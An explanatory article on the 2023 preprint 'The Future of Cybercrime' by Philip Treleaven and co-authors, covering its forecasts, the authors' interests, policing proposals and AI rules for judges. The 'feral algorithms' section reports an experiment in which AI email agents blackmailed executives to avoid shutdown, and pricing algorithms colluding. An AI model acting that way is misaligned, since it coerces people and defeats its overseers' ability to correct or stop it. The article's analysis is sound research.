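# "The Future of Cybercrime" (2023): Philip Treleaven and co-authors on AI and a coming surge in crime

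## What is the paper, and who wrote it?

*The Future of Cybercrime: AI and Emerging Technologies Are Creating a Cybercrime Tsunami* is a 2023 paper by the computer scientist Philip Treleaven of University College London (UCL) and eight co-authors. Their central claim is that artificial intelligence, combined with other new technologies, will greatly increase cybercrime, meaning crime that targets or uses computers. Treleaven also thinks law enforcement is unprepared. In a June 2023 talk on the same subject, he called "awareness" the major challenge and asked for training for police, regulators and politicians.

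The paper is a preprint, released without a journal's peer review. It is on SSRN, a public server for research papers, under the number 4507244. No journal version seems to have followed. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) still cite the SSRN posting in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of how criminals use AI, giving only 2023 as its date. St Pauls Chambers, the barristers' chambers of co-author Jeremy Barnett, uses the phrase "published paper" in its notice *The Future of Cybercrime*, presumably in the looser sense that the public can read it.

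The same notice describes the work as a review from the standpoint of cybercrime and law enforcement. A review gathers and argues from what other people have found or built, and an extract on courts that St Pauls Chambers reprinted follows this approach. Treleaven and his co-authors first observe that British prosecutions increasingly rely on digital evidence, such as police body-camera footage, mobile-phone location data and messages from the encrypted phone network EncroChat. They then borrow the legal writer Richard Susskind's distinction between software that predicts case outcomes and software that generates text for reviewing contracts, and name one commercial product of each type. Finally, they cite a 1977 article by the law professor Anthony D'Amato, who asked whether computers could or should replace judges and concluded that some parts of human judgement should stay out of algorithms.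 The extract contains citations and examples but no measurements by the authors.

Hughes and colleagues surveyed research on AI and cybercrime, sorted it by type of evidence, and classed this paper among the "solely theoretical models" of possible disruption. A "model" here is a reasoned account of what could happen, and need not involve equations or a simulation. Other studies in the survey used case reports, interviews with police or posts on criminal forums. By that classification, the paper has no data of its own, and the "tsunami" in its title is a judgement about where the technology will lead rather than a projection from crime figures.

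### The talk in Guernsey

Treleaven's talk is the fullest companion to the paper. He gave it in Guernsey, a Channel Island with a large finance industry, at a conference that the island's financial regulator hosted jointly with the promotional body Guernsey Finance. The date on the Guernsey Financial Services Commission's *Past events* page is 28 June 2023. On the first slide after the title, Treleaven, in *AI + Emerging Technologies and future Cybercrime*, wrote that the major challenge is "Awareness", and listed four fields under it:

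- DeepTech, his collective name for AI and other emerging technologies
- CrimeTech, the innovations of cybercriminals
- InfoSec, the technology that protects information
- LawTech, the technology of law enforcement

Awareness was also what the local press took away. *Guernsey Press*, in *The biggest problem is awareness* (2023), quoted Treleaven as calling cybercrime "a parallel world", and reported that collaboration between criminals was rising and that blockchain was then the biggest area of cybercrime. (A blockchain is a shared, tamper-resistant record of transactions, and cryptocurrencies run on it.)

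In the talk, Treleaven warned about AI but also encouraged its use. According to Bailiwick Express, a local news site, he told the conference that "the genie is already out of the bottle", that the payoff in wealth would be "absolutely huge", and that Guernsey firms ought to "gently experiment" with automating their compliance work.

The slides are limited evidence of what the paper argues. Their bullet points name crimes and technologies but give no date, probability or sum of money for any forecast. Treleaven alone wrote the slides, while the paper has nine authors, so a point he made on stage may appear in the paper in another form, or not at all.

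### The authors and their interests

Treleaven came to cybercrime through finance. In 2023, Bailiwick Express described him as director of the UK Centre for Financial Computing. The career summary on his slides listed 25 years of work on automated fraud detection, including the London Stock Exchange's first system for spotting insider dealing (trading on information the public does not have). It also listed 16 years of work with banks and funds on algorithmic trading, where software decides when to buy and sell. His current work was on automating financial regulation with AI and blockchain. He had also co-founded nine start-ups and advised the Bank of England, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and several foreign governments.

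That history influenced the argument. Fraud detectors look for transactions that do not fit the normal pattern, and Treleaven proposed monitoring algorithms in the same way, in real time, for unexpected behaviour. He warned that trading algorithms could set off market crises, and cited the "flash crash" of 2010 as a precedent. He also pointed to financial regulators as the example for lawmakers who want to respond quickly to new crimes.

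Jeremy Barnett has practised as a barrister since 1980 and, by his chambers' account, has defended hundreds of people and companies accused of fraud. He is also a recorder (a part-time judge) and an honorary professor of algorithmic regulation at UCL, according to St Pauls Chambers' *Jeremy Barnett provides his insight to the BBC*. He has advised cryptocurrency businesses and, according to St Pauls Chambers' *Our Expertise*, leads blockchain research through UCL and his own consultancy, Resilience Partners. He proposed the paper's separate category of "JudicialTech", which would have its own rules for judges who use AI.

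Four other co-authors ran or advised businesses close to the subject:

- **Andrew Bud** is the founder and chief executive of iProov, which checks over the internet that a person's face matches their identity documents. Bud (2022), in *Emerging Threats In The Remote ID Environment*, put the company at 170 staff and about 20 million checks a month, for governments and banks among others.
- **Adriano Koshiyama** co-founded Holistic AI and is its co-chief executive. The OECD's contributor page *Adriano Koshiyama* describes the firm as a start-up for software that audits AI systems and manages their risks. He holds a doctorate from UCL and, according to Holistic AI's *Adriano Koshiyama*, an honorary fellowship there.
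- **Charles Kerrigan** is a partner at the law firm CMS, in its team for emerging technology. Holistic AI's *Charles Kerrigan* also lists him as an adviser to Holistic AI, Koshiyama's company, and to a cryptocurrency fund.
- **Sally Sfeir-Tait**, a former lawyer and regulator, is chief executive and co-founder of RegulAItion, as Innovate UK KTN's *AI for Services Podcast Episode 2* introduces her. The company's platform lets financial firms learn from one another's data without handing it over. Sfeir-Tait explained to the trade publication A-Team Insight that "the algorithm goes to the data", and the publication presented financial crime as a main use.

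Several of these profiles are undated, so they are only a rough guide to what their subjects were doing in 2023. Daniel Brown is probably Dr Dan Brown of UCL. The Guernsey Financial Services Commission's conference programme, *AI & Finance in Guernsey* (2023), lists Dr Brown as a speaker alongside Treleaven, on the automation of financial services. The other two of the nine authors are Enzo Fenoglio and Martin Schoernig.

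So at least five of the authors earned money, or stood to earn it, from identity checks, AI auditing, legal advice or data tools against financial crime. Some of the proposed remedies resemble services such as Holistic AI's audits and iProov's face checks. In his slides, Treleaven called for "algorithm authentication", a way of proving that an algorithm or an avatar is what it appears to be, and for algorithms with a built-in understanding of bias, fairness and legality. iProov made a related case to officials that year. In a presentation, *Identifying, Defending and Protecting Against Emerging Threats to Biometric Face Verification*, iProov manager Bird (2023) cited a European forecast that criminal groups and hackers for hire would probably be able to use deepfakes in disinformation campaigns by 2030. Deepfakes are sounds, images or videos that AI makes to pass as a real person or event.

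These authors would gain from an alarmed readership, and because the review has no data of its own, the reader depends heavily on their judgement of what matters. Hughes and colleagues make a similar complaint about reports from security companies, though not about this paper. They point out that such companies have reason to present a few criminals' experiments as a major phenomenon. None of this shows that the forecast is wrong. A company that checks millions of faces a month sees attacks that a university department does not, and a fraud barrister knows how offenders work.

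The nine authors are a circle of colleagues around UCL with a shared outlook, so their agreement counts for less than that of nine strangers would. Barnett and Treleaven wrote together on algorithmic dispute resolution in 2017, and Koshiyama and Treleaven on algorithm auditing in 2021. Kerrigan advised Koshiyama's firm and edited a textbook on AI law to which Barnett contributed.

### The basic terms

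Treleaven defined cybercrime for his Guernsey audience as "criminal activities carried out using computers or internet", and divided it into two classes. In the first, the device is the target. His examples were phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords, money or access), denial of service (flooding a website with traffic until it fails) and ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays). In the second, the device is a tool for harming people, as in deepfakes and romance scams.

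Criminologists often divide cybercrime differently. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026), a study of online trafficking, sets apart "cyber-dependent" crimes, such as hacking and ransomware, which could not occur without digital technology. The usual counterpart is "cyber-enabled" crime, such as fraud, which is older than computers but easier with them. Treleaven's distinction is harder to apply, as his own slides show. Later in the talk, he lists deepfakes under devices as targets and moves extortion by phishing and malware to devices as tools. Phishing fits both classes, since the message deceives a person and the password then gives access to a machine.

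His subject was also wider than crime in the legal sense. One slide is headed "illegal to deceptive", and Treleaven included website designs that trick customers into overpaying, addictive games and state surveillance. Much of this is lawful in many countries. A forecast that counts such practices will show a surge sooner, and a larger one, than a forecast that counts only offences. The legal boundary is also unsettled. UNICRI (2026), the United Nations' institute for research on crime and justice, treats the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention as one of the main binding frameworks for aligning national offences and notes that a newer UN convention is still under debate. It expects AI-assisted fraud to prolong the arguments over definitions.

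Cybercrime-as-a-service is a market in which specialists rent out criminal tools and labour. Hughes and colleagues trace how it arose. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a small number of skilled hobbyists built their own tools and broke into networks. Later, some began to sell tools, but these were hard to use, so a second trade grew up in helping buyers set them up. Sellers then found it more profitable to keep the tool and sell access to it, with support included. Separate businesses could now handle different steps of a single crime. One group breaks into computers and sells the access, while another rents out a botnet, a network of hijacked machines controlled by one operator. The final customer needs little technical skill. Treleaven was referring to this market when he spoke of the "industrialization" of cybercrime and of criminals becoming more specialised and collaborative. The market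 could also help AI spread through crime without every offender having to master it, since one supplier can adopt a new tool on behalf of all its customers.

By "emerging technologies" Treleaven meant three groups besides AI. The first was new ways of interacting with computers, from chatbots to virtual worlds. The second was blockchain, along with cryptocurrencies and "smart contracts", which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. The third was decentralised systems, including the "internet of things", meaning connected devices in vehicles, machines and buildings.

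Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, sound, video or program code on request. In mid-2023 it was new to most people, as the chatbot ChatGPT had come out only in late 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of online text how to produce human-like replies. Hughes and colleagues recall that programmers then mostly used chatbots in place of reference sheets and question-and-answer sites, asking for a piece of code, copying it out and running it themselves. AI agents, in which a model issues commands, reads the results and carries on in a loop, came into wide use later. Treleaven used the word "agents" for anyone or anything that acts online, including people and companies. He told his audience that existing algorithms were good at focused analysis but misread results, sometimes "hallucinated" and were poor at long-term forecasting.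 His warning covered tools that anyone could use in 2023, but also superintelligence, which nobody had built and which he placed in the future. He defined it as a self-aware system that surpasses human cognitive abilities.

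## Which crimes does it forecast, and how would AI cause them?

The paper covers much more than hacking and fraud. According to St Pauls Chambers, it links AI and other emerging technologies to digital, physical and political security. Treleaven's Guernsey talk was just as broad, covering ransomware, political manipulation and armed robots. His starting point, quoted in Guernsey Finance's *Guernsey has the Potential to be a World Leader* (2023), was that emerging technology brings opportunity "for both entrepreneurs and criminals".

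That is a reason for crime to change, but not to grow, because banks and police get the new technology too. Treleaven gave further reasons across several slides of the talk. Put in order, they form a causal argument, though he assumed several of its steps.

### The causal argument

The forecast begins with generative AI, which makes it easier to persuade people and write programs. Treleaven told his audience that such AI could already produce convincing fakes and that criminals were using it to write programs. His slides cite no cases, but this was the easiest step to believe in 2023 because anyone could try the tools. *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (King, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) had already cited published experiments in automating fraud against social media users.

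Treleaven left out the economics, which explain why AI would lead to more crime. Greatrix, in *AI enabled future crime*, describes them for blackmail, which is profitable only if the victim will pay more to suppress the evidence than it cost to find. If investigating one person costs £500 and a typical victim pays £300 (both figures are invented), the blackmailer loses money. If software cuts the cost to £5, blackmailing every such victim becomes profitable. Similarly, a phishing message written for one person is more convincing than a mass mailing but takes longer to write. AI can tailor a message to each recipient, and vary the wording "at almost no cost" to find out what works.

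Offenders then need a way to collect money from strangers, and Treleaven simply assumed that extortionists would ask for cryptocurrency. It crosses borders without a bank that could block the payment. It is less clear whether it also hides the payment. Treleaven himself described the technology behind it as an "audit trail", and on many blockchains anyone can follow the coins from one account to the next, though it is hard to find out who owns an account. Criminals can also use cryptocurrency as bait or steal it. *Crypto-currency enabled future crime* (Akartuna, 2021) mentions the OneCoin scam and the hacking of the Mt Gox currency exchange.

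Every internet-connected device is another target. An attacker who hijacks a camera, for example, can add it to a botnet and use it against others. UNICRI's *AI in cybersecurity* (2026) makes the same link, and describes AI as having expanded the reach of cybercrime "to everything". But more devices mean more crime only if their security is poor and attackers can profit from them. Treleaven gave a reason to expect weak defences in just one group, small and medium-sized firms, which often lack the means to spot unusual activity on their systems.

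Criminals also specialise. UNICRI's *Tracking the unseen* (2026) supports this, finding that cybercrime-as-a-service has allowed organised criminals with relatively little technical skill to enter cybercrime. Treleaven added that criminals and state operatives were increasingly collaborating, and named Iran, Russia and North Korea. If he was right, attacks could become more severe as well as more frequent, because a state can offer criminals money and protection from arrest.

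Treleaven called the result "a perfect storm". His forecast also depends on attackers gaining more from the new technology than defenders, who use AI too, as he knew from his own work on fraud detection. He came closest to defending this assumption when he complained that police, regulators and politicians lacked awareness. If they and the banks caught up, cheaper phishing might only mean that filters block more messages.

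### The forecasts

Treleaven expected criminals to use deepfakes to create bogus influencers, push up share prices, damage reputations and extort money. Besides ransomware, he described blackmailers who need no fake because they threaten to expose people's real visits to illegal or embarrassing sites.

He also thought attacks on data and connected devices were becoming more expensive and AI was making botnets more sophisticated. He expected criminals to take control of servers and whole networks of devices in denial-of-service attacks. His list included cyberterrorism, meaning politically motivated attacks that cause severe disruption or widespread fear.

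In his boldest wording, he told the audience to expect "a major expansion" of espionage and the dark web, the part of the internet reached with special software that hides users' identities. He said companies, governments and criminal organisations would all spy more and increasingly work together. The dark web would grow as criminals colluded with "rogue governments".

Several forecasts concerned the "metaverse", a network of shared virtual worlds that technology companies were then promoting. Treleaven thought anonymity, deepfakes and virtual worlds would together lead to more "illegal deviant content" and more extortion of the people who viewed it. He also worried about "play-to-earn" games, which reward players with digital tokens and can encourage compulsive play.

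The rest of the list has less to do with crime as police understand it. Governments would increasingly use spyware against opponents, and companies would face spyware used for industrial espionage. Algorithms would manipulate voters and destabilise markets. Legitimate companies would "increasingly 'trick' online customers" with inflated prices while trying to protect their reputations. The list also includes China's Social Credit System, robots with autonomous weapons, and even predictive policing, which "The Future of Cybercrime" also discusses as a future tool for law enforcement.

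This wide definition makes it hard to assess the claim that "cybercrime" will surge. Ransom payments, addictive games and government surveillance programmes can't sensibly be added together, so there is no total that could rise. Growth also wouldn't necessarily concern the police. If online shops adopted more misleading designs while hacking and fraud stayed flat, "cybercrime" in this sense would grow, but the extra cases would go to consumer regulators, not the police. Surveillance by a state under its own laws would be a matter for parliaments and courts.

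Campedelli's *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) has a tidier scheme for classifying misconduct by AI systems. "Deviant" behaviour departs from technical or social expectations, "unlawful" behaviour breaks some rule, including civil law and regulations, and "criminal" behaviour breaks criminal law. He includes deviance because it may reveal a weakness before anyone commits a crime. That also gives Treleaven a good reason to monitor misleading websites, but not to count them as crimes.

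### Device as target or device as tool?

Treleaven was inconsistent about which of his two classes deepfakes and extortion belong to. A hypothetical case shows why they are hard to classify.

An offender could copy a manager's photographs from a social network, use AI to make a fake sexual video of her, and email it to her with a threat to send it to her colleagues unless she pays. The device is a tool in this crime, because he has not attacked any computer. If she also clicks a link in the email that installs a program to copy her address book and lock her files, her computer becomes a target. In the same afternoon, and with the same ransom demand, he could use the fake face to pass her bank's identity check, which would deceive a machine as well as a person.

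Maras, in *AI crime*, uses a finer division, taken mostly from the criminologist David Wall. Hacking the manager's computer is a crime "against the machine", and extorting money from her is a crime "using the machine". The video itself may be a crime "in the machine", in places where the law bans sexual images made without consent. The case still falls into several classes, but each now corresponds to an offence that a prosecutor could charge. Treleaven's division requires putting the whole episode in one class, and two police forces that chose differently would report different trends from the same cases.

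### Criminal and feral algorithms

The forecast is most speculative about algorithms, which Treleaven called "new actors" in crime, alongside people and companies. He distinguished criminal algorithms, which somebody deliberately builds to commit crimes, from feral ones, which end up committing crimes without anyone having intended it. His definitions overlap, since one slide also counts software "evolving to commit crimes" as criminal. He also mentioned "virus-like" algorithms, which people create on purpose but which then copy themselves out of control.

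Criminologists had begun to sort such cases before the talk. Hayward and Maas (2026), in *Inteligência artificial e crime*, a Portuguese translation of their 2021 article, distinguish crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. A fraudster who clones a voice commits a crime with AI. Someone who corrupts a model's training data commits a crime against AI. In a crime by AI, the system's own autonomy leads to the unlawful act. Campedelli's example is a program that bought illegal goods online.

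Most of the crimes Treleaven forecasts are crimes with AI, but his feral algorithms count as crimes by AI. Criminal algorithms could be either, depending on how much their makers let the software decide. He says little about crimes against AI beyond mentioning "deliberately biased training data". The omission is odd in a forecast about a world that runs on AI, because every new system is another possible target.

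Campedelli's categories come closest to Treleaven's pair of criminal and feral algorithms. He separates "maliciously aligned" systems, which people design for illicit ends, from "unplanned emergent deviance", which arises when AI agents interact. Treleaven imagined feral algorithms that "corrupt or conspire with other Superintelligence algorithms", and defined superintelligence as self-aware. Campedelli's account requires neither self-awareness nor superhuman ability. He reports that pricing algorithms in Germany's petrol market learned to keep prices high together, although nobody had told them to collude. A group of programs may therefore do something unlawful even when each one works as its owner intended.

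This makes the idea of a feral algorithm more credible than Treleaven's own version of it. A later experiment that UNICRI describes does the same. AI agents had simple instructions to manage a company's emails and promote its goals. Some models blackmailed executives to avoid being shut down, in some cases in over 90% of trials. This was only a test, but the models were ordinary commercial ones rather than superintelligences.

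Feral algorithms are also hard for the law to deal with. *The new actor* (2025) examines what happens when AI joins the three traditional parties in criminal justice, the perpetrator, the victim and the justice system. AI has no legal personality, so a court cannot convict it. The police can look for the person who built or used a criminal algorithm, but there may be nobody who meant the harm a feral one causes, and Campedelli warns of a "liability gap". Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, finds similar gaps where AI agents hire people to carry out parts of a crime. Those people's liability probably depends on what they knew, and some may not know they are taking part in a crime.

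Bailiwick Express reported that at the Guernsey conference, Maury Shenk, founder of the company LearnerShape, counted professionalised cybercrime among the bigger risks of AI and superintelligent machines wiping out humanity among the smaller ones.

### An earlier forecast at the same university

Shenk ranked the risks, whereas Treleaven's "perfect storm" lists ten threats alphabetically, from cyber extortion to weaponisation. Readers therefore can't tell whether he feared autonomous weapons more than addictive games. Researchers at UCL's Dawes Centre for Future Crime had already tried a more systematic approach. They collected possible AI crimes from research, news and fiction, then held a two-day workshop in February 2019 and published the results in 2020.

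The 31 delegates included 14 academics, 10 people from government, police and defence, and 7 from private companies. One of those companies was Andrew Bud's firm, iProov. Working in groups of four to six, the delegates looked up to 15 years ahead and rated each crime on four scales:

- harm to victims or society
- profit to the criminal, which could mean money or another goal, such as terror
- achievability, or how feasible the crime would be
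- difficulty of defeat, or how hard it would be to prevent, detect or make unprofitable

For each scale, a group placed sticky notes on a grid with many spaces in the middle and few at the ends. This stopped the delegates from calling everything severe. The organisers merged similar crimes into 18 categories, averaged the groups' ratings, and gave each category a combined score:

severity = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit)

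The first sum represents how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second represents how much damage it would do. The crime's score is the smaller of the two, so it is high only if both sums are high. For example, a crime that gets 2 for likelihood and −1 for damage has a score of −1.

Fake audio and video of real people came top, with high ratings on all four scales. The delegates imagined, for instance, a criminal posing as someone's child on a video call to ask for money. They doubted that software could always detect such fakes, so people might have to stop trusting what they see, which would itself be a harm. The other five threats in the highest group were driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail, and fake news written by AI. Greatrix explains that the threats at the low end were "burglar bots" that climb through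 letterboxes, which a simple cage would stop, and AI-assisted stalking, which does great harm to individuals but cannot operate at scale.

Four of the top six (impersonation, phishing, blackmail and fake news) also appear in Treleaven's talk. UCL researchers were therefore expecting much the same crimes nearly four years before ChatGPT came out, and generative AI later made that forecast more plausible.

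The workshop's ratings are still opinions. The organisers acknowledged that the delegates' concerns reflected the news of the day, and that the "profit" from a terrorist attack is hardly comparable with the profit from embezzlement. They also defined crime broadly, including threats that were not yet illegal because the law might change. But they used this definition to decide what to rate, and did not claim that total crime would rise. Critics can also identify exactly which rating they disagree with. Someone who thinks deepfakes are easy to detect can change that rating and see how the ranking changes, which is impossible with Treleaven's list.

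### Which forecasts can be tested?

None of Treleaven's forecasts can be tested as worded, because they give no dates or numbers, but some are about things researchers could measure.

| Forecast | Possible test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, including ransomware, become more expensive | Average cost per attack, year by year | Many victims keep quiet |
| AI makes botnets more sophisticated | Examination of captured malicious software | "Sophisticated" needs a definition |
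| The dark web undergoes "a major expansion" | Counts of users, sites or sales | He gave no threshold for "major" |
| States and criminals collaborate more | Criminal charges and sanctions that name both | Both sides hide the connection |
| Companies trick customers more often | Repeated surveys of the same websites | Crime figures leave out lawful practices |

The overall surge is harder to test because the result depends on what one counts. UNICRI cites more than $16 billion in losses reported to the FBI for 2024, and an estimate that scammers stole over $442 billion worldwide in 2024–25. The figures differ in geography and method, and neither covers everything on Treleaven's list.

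Even a clear rise in crime would not show that AI had caused it. Police would also have to record whether offenders used AI, and Maras reports that no standard system for collecting such data exists worldwide. A single well-documented crime by a feral algorithm could prove that such algorithms exist, but because Treleaven gives no deadline, years without one could not prove him wrong.

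## What does it ask of police, courts and lawmakers?

Police and regulators usually act after the event, against people they can identify, inside one country. The legal scholars Do and Selvadurai (2025), in *Future Crime*, quote Treleaven and his co-authors on why cybercrime is hard to police this way. Deepfakes and misinformation call for "near real-time intervention". The people behind them are increasingly anonymous, and some of the actors are algorithms. New abuses also appear in parts of the internet unfamiliar to officials, such as TikTok, where young influencers give financial advice to their fans.

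In Guernsey, Treleaven made eight recommendations. He gave no costs or timetable and did not say who should carry out some of them, so the third column below includes likely candidates as well as those he named.

| Recommendation | In practice | Who would act | Gap it would close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning | A systematic search for early signs of new threats and useful technologies | Governments, police, universities | Police learn of a method only when victims report it |
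| Knowledge transfer | Training in the technology of criminals and of police | Police, regulators, politicians | Officials lack awareness |
| Shared infrastructure | Secure networks and common data formats | National police forces | Forces cannot easily combine their information |
| Predictive analytics | AI that searches large amounts of data for signs of future cybercrimes | Police analysts | Policing starts after the harm |
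| Rapid-start laws | Legal powers to respond quickly to new kinds of cybercrime | Justice ministries, politicians | Offenders change faster than statutes |
| Sandboxes | A secure environment for running untested software | Police and their suppliers | New tools reach live cases untested |
| Self-reporting | Developers regulate themselves and report criminal trends | AI companies and programmers | Developers see misuse before police do |
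| Tech sprints | Short events at which programmers build tools for police | Programmers, police | Police lack technical staff |

Horizon scanning was the least new of these, because UCL had already set up the Dawes Centre to do it, as Greatrix noted in 2020. Knowledge transfer means getting the findings to a detective or a minister, which is harder.

Common data formats would let police forces read each other's files, but courts would still have to decide whether to trust an AI tool's analysis of them. Marotta and Madnick (2025), in *The UN cybercrime treaty and AI*, found that countries have no shared system for exchanging AI-related evidence and no common standards for examining an AI system after a crime. Lawal and Jones, in *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, describe a similar problem within one country. An AI tool's output may shape an intelligence report, which leads to an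 investigation and then to evidence in court. Someone has to record each step so that the defence can challenge it.

Self-reporting looks like the weakest of the eight. A company may not want to publicise misuse of its product, and a developer who releases a model for anyone to download cannot watch what people do with it. Lawal and Jones summarise a March 2025 workshop on AI and crime, where participants agreed that neither self-regulation nor a ban on open models would be enough. They preferred several layers of safeguards, including filtered training data and limits on harmful requests.

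### Can criminal law move as fast as financial regulation?

Besides rapid-start laws, Treleaven borrowed other ideas from financial regulation. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority popularised the sandbox and has run tech sprints since 2016. Self-reporting resembles banks' duty to tell the authorities about suspicious transactions. But a British banker who fails to report them can go to prison, whereas Treleaven wanted to "encourage" developers to self-report.

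Sandboxes have spread despite little evidence of their wider benefits. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, found signs that they help the firms that take part, but no evidence on whether they improve regulation or whether the resulting products benefit anyone else. She studied financial sandboxes, which combine official guidance with relaxed rules. Treleaven's version is more modest, since police could test software securely without relaxing any rules. It would be troubling if a force used the sandbox to try a tool on real suspects without the usual safeguards. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI, though not specifically for police tools.

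The comparison with finance fails for rapid-start laws. A financial regulator can change its rulebook quickly because parliament gave it that power over firms that chose to enter a licensed trade. Criminal law applies to everyone, and the European Convention on Human Rights forbids convicting people of acts that were not crimes when they did them. If someone sells a new voice-cloning tool to fraudsters in March and parliament bans it in April, the ban cannot cover the March sales, though an older, broader fraud offence might.

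Governments can make criminal laws quickly if parliament sets the limits beforehand. British ministers can already put a new drug under temporary control for up to a year while experts assess it. Software would be harder to define than a drug, which a chemist can identify by its molecule. A fraudster and a film studio may use the same voice-cloning program. The Crime and Policing Bill, which was before the British Parliament when Lawal and Jones wrote, avoids this difficulty by targeting AI models optimised to make child sexual abuse imagery, since such models have no comparable innocent use.

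*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article, disputes that rapid technological change requires equally rapid lawmaking, and treats hasty law as itself a threat. This argument goes too far for abuse imagery, where the law had a specific gap. But it is a fair warning about a standing power to create offences quickly, because ministers would be tempted to use that power before anyone had checked the existing law.

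### Predictive policing

Predictive analytics could just mean spotting an attack while criminals are preparing it. On a later slide, Treleaven went further. He foresaw systems for "apprehending and detaining people before they have the opportunity to commit a crime", but listed no safeguards.

The case for acting early is strongest where punishment comes too late or never. In 2021, ransomware shut down computers at Memorial Health System in Ohio, which had to divert emergency patients and cancel operations. In 2019, Baltimore refused to pay a ransom of about $80,000 and then spent about $18 million on recovery. Do and Selvadurai, who recount both attacks, found no public report of an arrest for the Baltimore attack.

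But those cases offer little support for preventive detention. Police who cannot identify or extradite attackers after a crime are unlikely to catch them beforehand. They would probably arrest people who are easier to reach, such as local teenagers who visit hacking forums.

The software would also make mistakes, which matter more when the offence is rare. Suppose that 100 people in a city of one million will commit a serious cybercrime next year, and that police software flags 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These figures are invented, and they assume very accurate software.

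- Future offenders flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- Other people flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Share of flagged people who would offend: 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

If police detained everyone on the list, they would lock up about 101 innocent people for each offender. With the false-alarm rate cut to 0.1%, they would still lock up about ten. The list would be far more accurate if police started with evidence. If they screened 1,000 people with known links to criminal groups, and 100 of those people were going to offend, the software would flag 99 offenders and nine others at the original error rates.

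Fraud detection, Treleaven's own field, has the same weakness, but a customer wrongly flagged by a bank may lose only a few minutes on the phone. Here, a person wrongly flagged is detained and has no good way to contest it, because nobody can produce an alibi for a crime that has not happened. The prediction could be proved wrong only if the person stayed free and did not commit the crime. If the software learned from arrest records, it may also send police back to the districts they already watch most. Software makes damaging errors even at the simpler task of recognising a face, and the AI incidents that Marotta and Madnick reviewed include wrongful arrests after misidentification.

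Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the crudest version of the idea, systems that predict solely from profiling or personality traits whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use software to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. This is close to the second calculation above, where police begin with evidence. Do and Selvadurai cite fines under the Act of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, though member states decide to what extent public bodies can be fined.

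The European Convention on Human Rights binds British police, though the Act does not. The Convention allows detention to prevent an offence only if police can point to a concrete and specific one. A high risk score alone would not meet that test. British forces do use AI before any charge. Lawal and Jones report that AI tools in UK criminal justice are used mostly in offender management, intelligence and investigation, and little in prosecution or sentencing.

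### Barnett's JudicialTech

In his talk, Treleaven treated the courts as another candidate for automation, with algorithms that estimate the risk of reoffending or settle disputes. Barnett was more cautious. As St Pauls Chambers describes it, his JudicialTech proposal is meant to promote debate about separate rules for judges and for the parties to a case, and does not yet specify those rules.

There are good reasons to treat barristers and judges separately. A barrister argues for one side, so the opposing barrister has a strong incentive to find any false citation. Nobody in the courtroom has the job of checking a judge's work, which is often prepared in private, even though the judge decides the case for both sides.

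The risks of the paper's two types of legal software, predictive and generative, also depend on who uses them. A claimant can use a forecast of the outcome to decide whether to settle, and is the one who loses out if it is wrong. A judge who relied on the same forecast would make it come true, and would tend to repeat whatever earlier courts had done. A generative tool may invent a precedent in a lawyer's draft argument, but the other side can look it up. If a judge uses one to summarise evidence, it may leave out a fact, and the parties may never find out.

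England and Wales now have separate rules of roughly the kind Barnett wanted, though no source attributes them to his proposal. The judiciary first issued guidance in December 2023. The current version, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), makes judges personally responsible for everything that appears in their name and tells them to read the underlying documents. They may use AI for summaries and administrative work, but the guidance advises against using it for legal research and analysis. Judges do not generally have to disclose how they prepared a judgment.

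In October 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* said that AI would support judicial decisions, not replace them. Scottish Legal News, in *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* (2026), reports that AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, which rules out letting a predictive tool decide. Judges may use only approved tools with web access switched off, and early pilots have concentrated on lower-risk tasks such as transcription and chronologies. The government has left these rules to the judges. In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Courts: Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the justice minister Baroness Levitt said that the independent judiciary has its own procedures and policies.

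Parties in civil cases may soon have stricter duties. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, wants witnesses of fact to declare that AI has not generated or influenced the substance of their statements. Expert witnesses would have to make a similar declaration, with enough detail for the other side to test their evidence. Lawyers could keep using AI for most other documents without declaring it, as long as a named lawyer takes responsibility. Legal Futures reported these recommendations in *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). They are not yet rules and would not apply to criminal trials.

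A witness would therefore have to disclose more than a judge. This is defensible, because a witness's own words are the evidence, while a judge gives reasons that a higher court can review. An appeal is less likely to catch something an AI summary left out, since the higher court reads the judgment and not the summary. The main protection is the instruction that judges read the original documents, but it is hard for an outsider to check that a judge has followed it.

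### What should a cybercrime law contain?

Treleaven's recommendations mostly concern what officials should know and which tools they should have. Do and Selvadurai draw on the paper for its account of new threats, but ask what the law itself should contain. They propose four criteria:

- clear definitions and a clear scope
- proportional and consistent penalties that take account of economic harm
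- measures that help victims recover
- enough certainty for people to know the rules, with enough flexibility to cope with new technology

Treleaven's list omits penalties and help for victims. Baltimore shows why victims need help, since the city and its residents bore the whole cost of recovery. Clear definitions would be a useful check on rapid-start laws, because a legislature in a hurry is more likely to leave terms ambiguous. American courts disagreed for years about what it means to exceed "authorized access" to a computer, until the question reached the Supreme Court in 2021. Do and Selvadurai do not test whether laws that meet their criteria reduce crime, and they do not explain how to choose when clarity and flexibility conflict.

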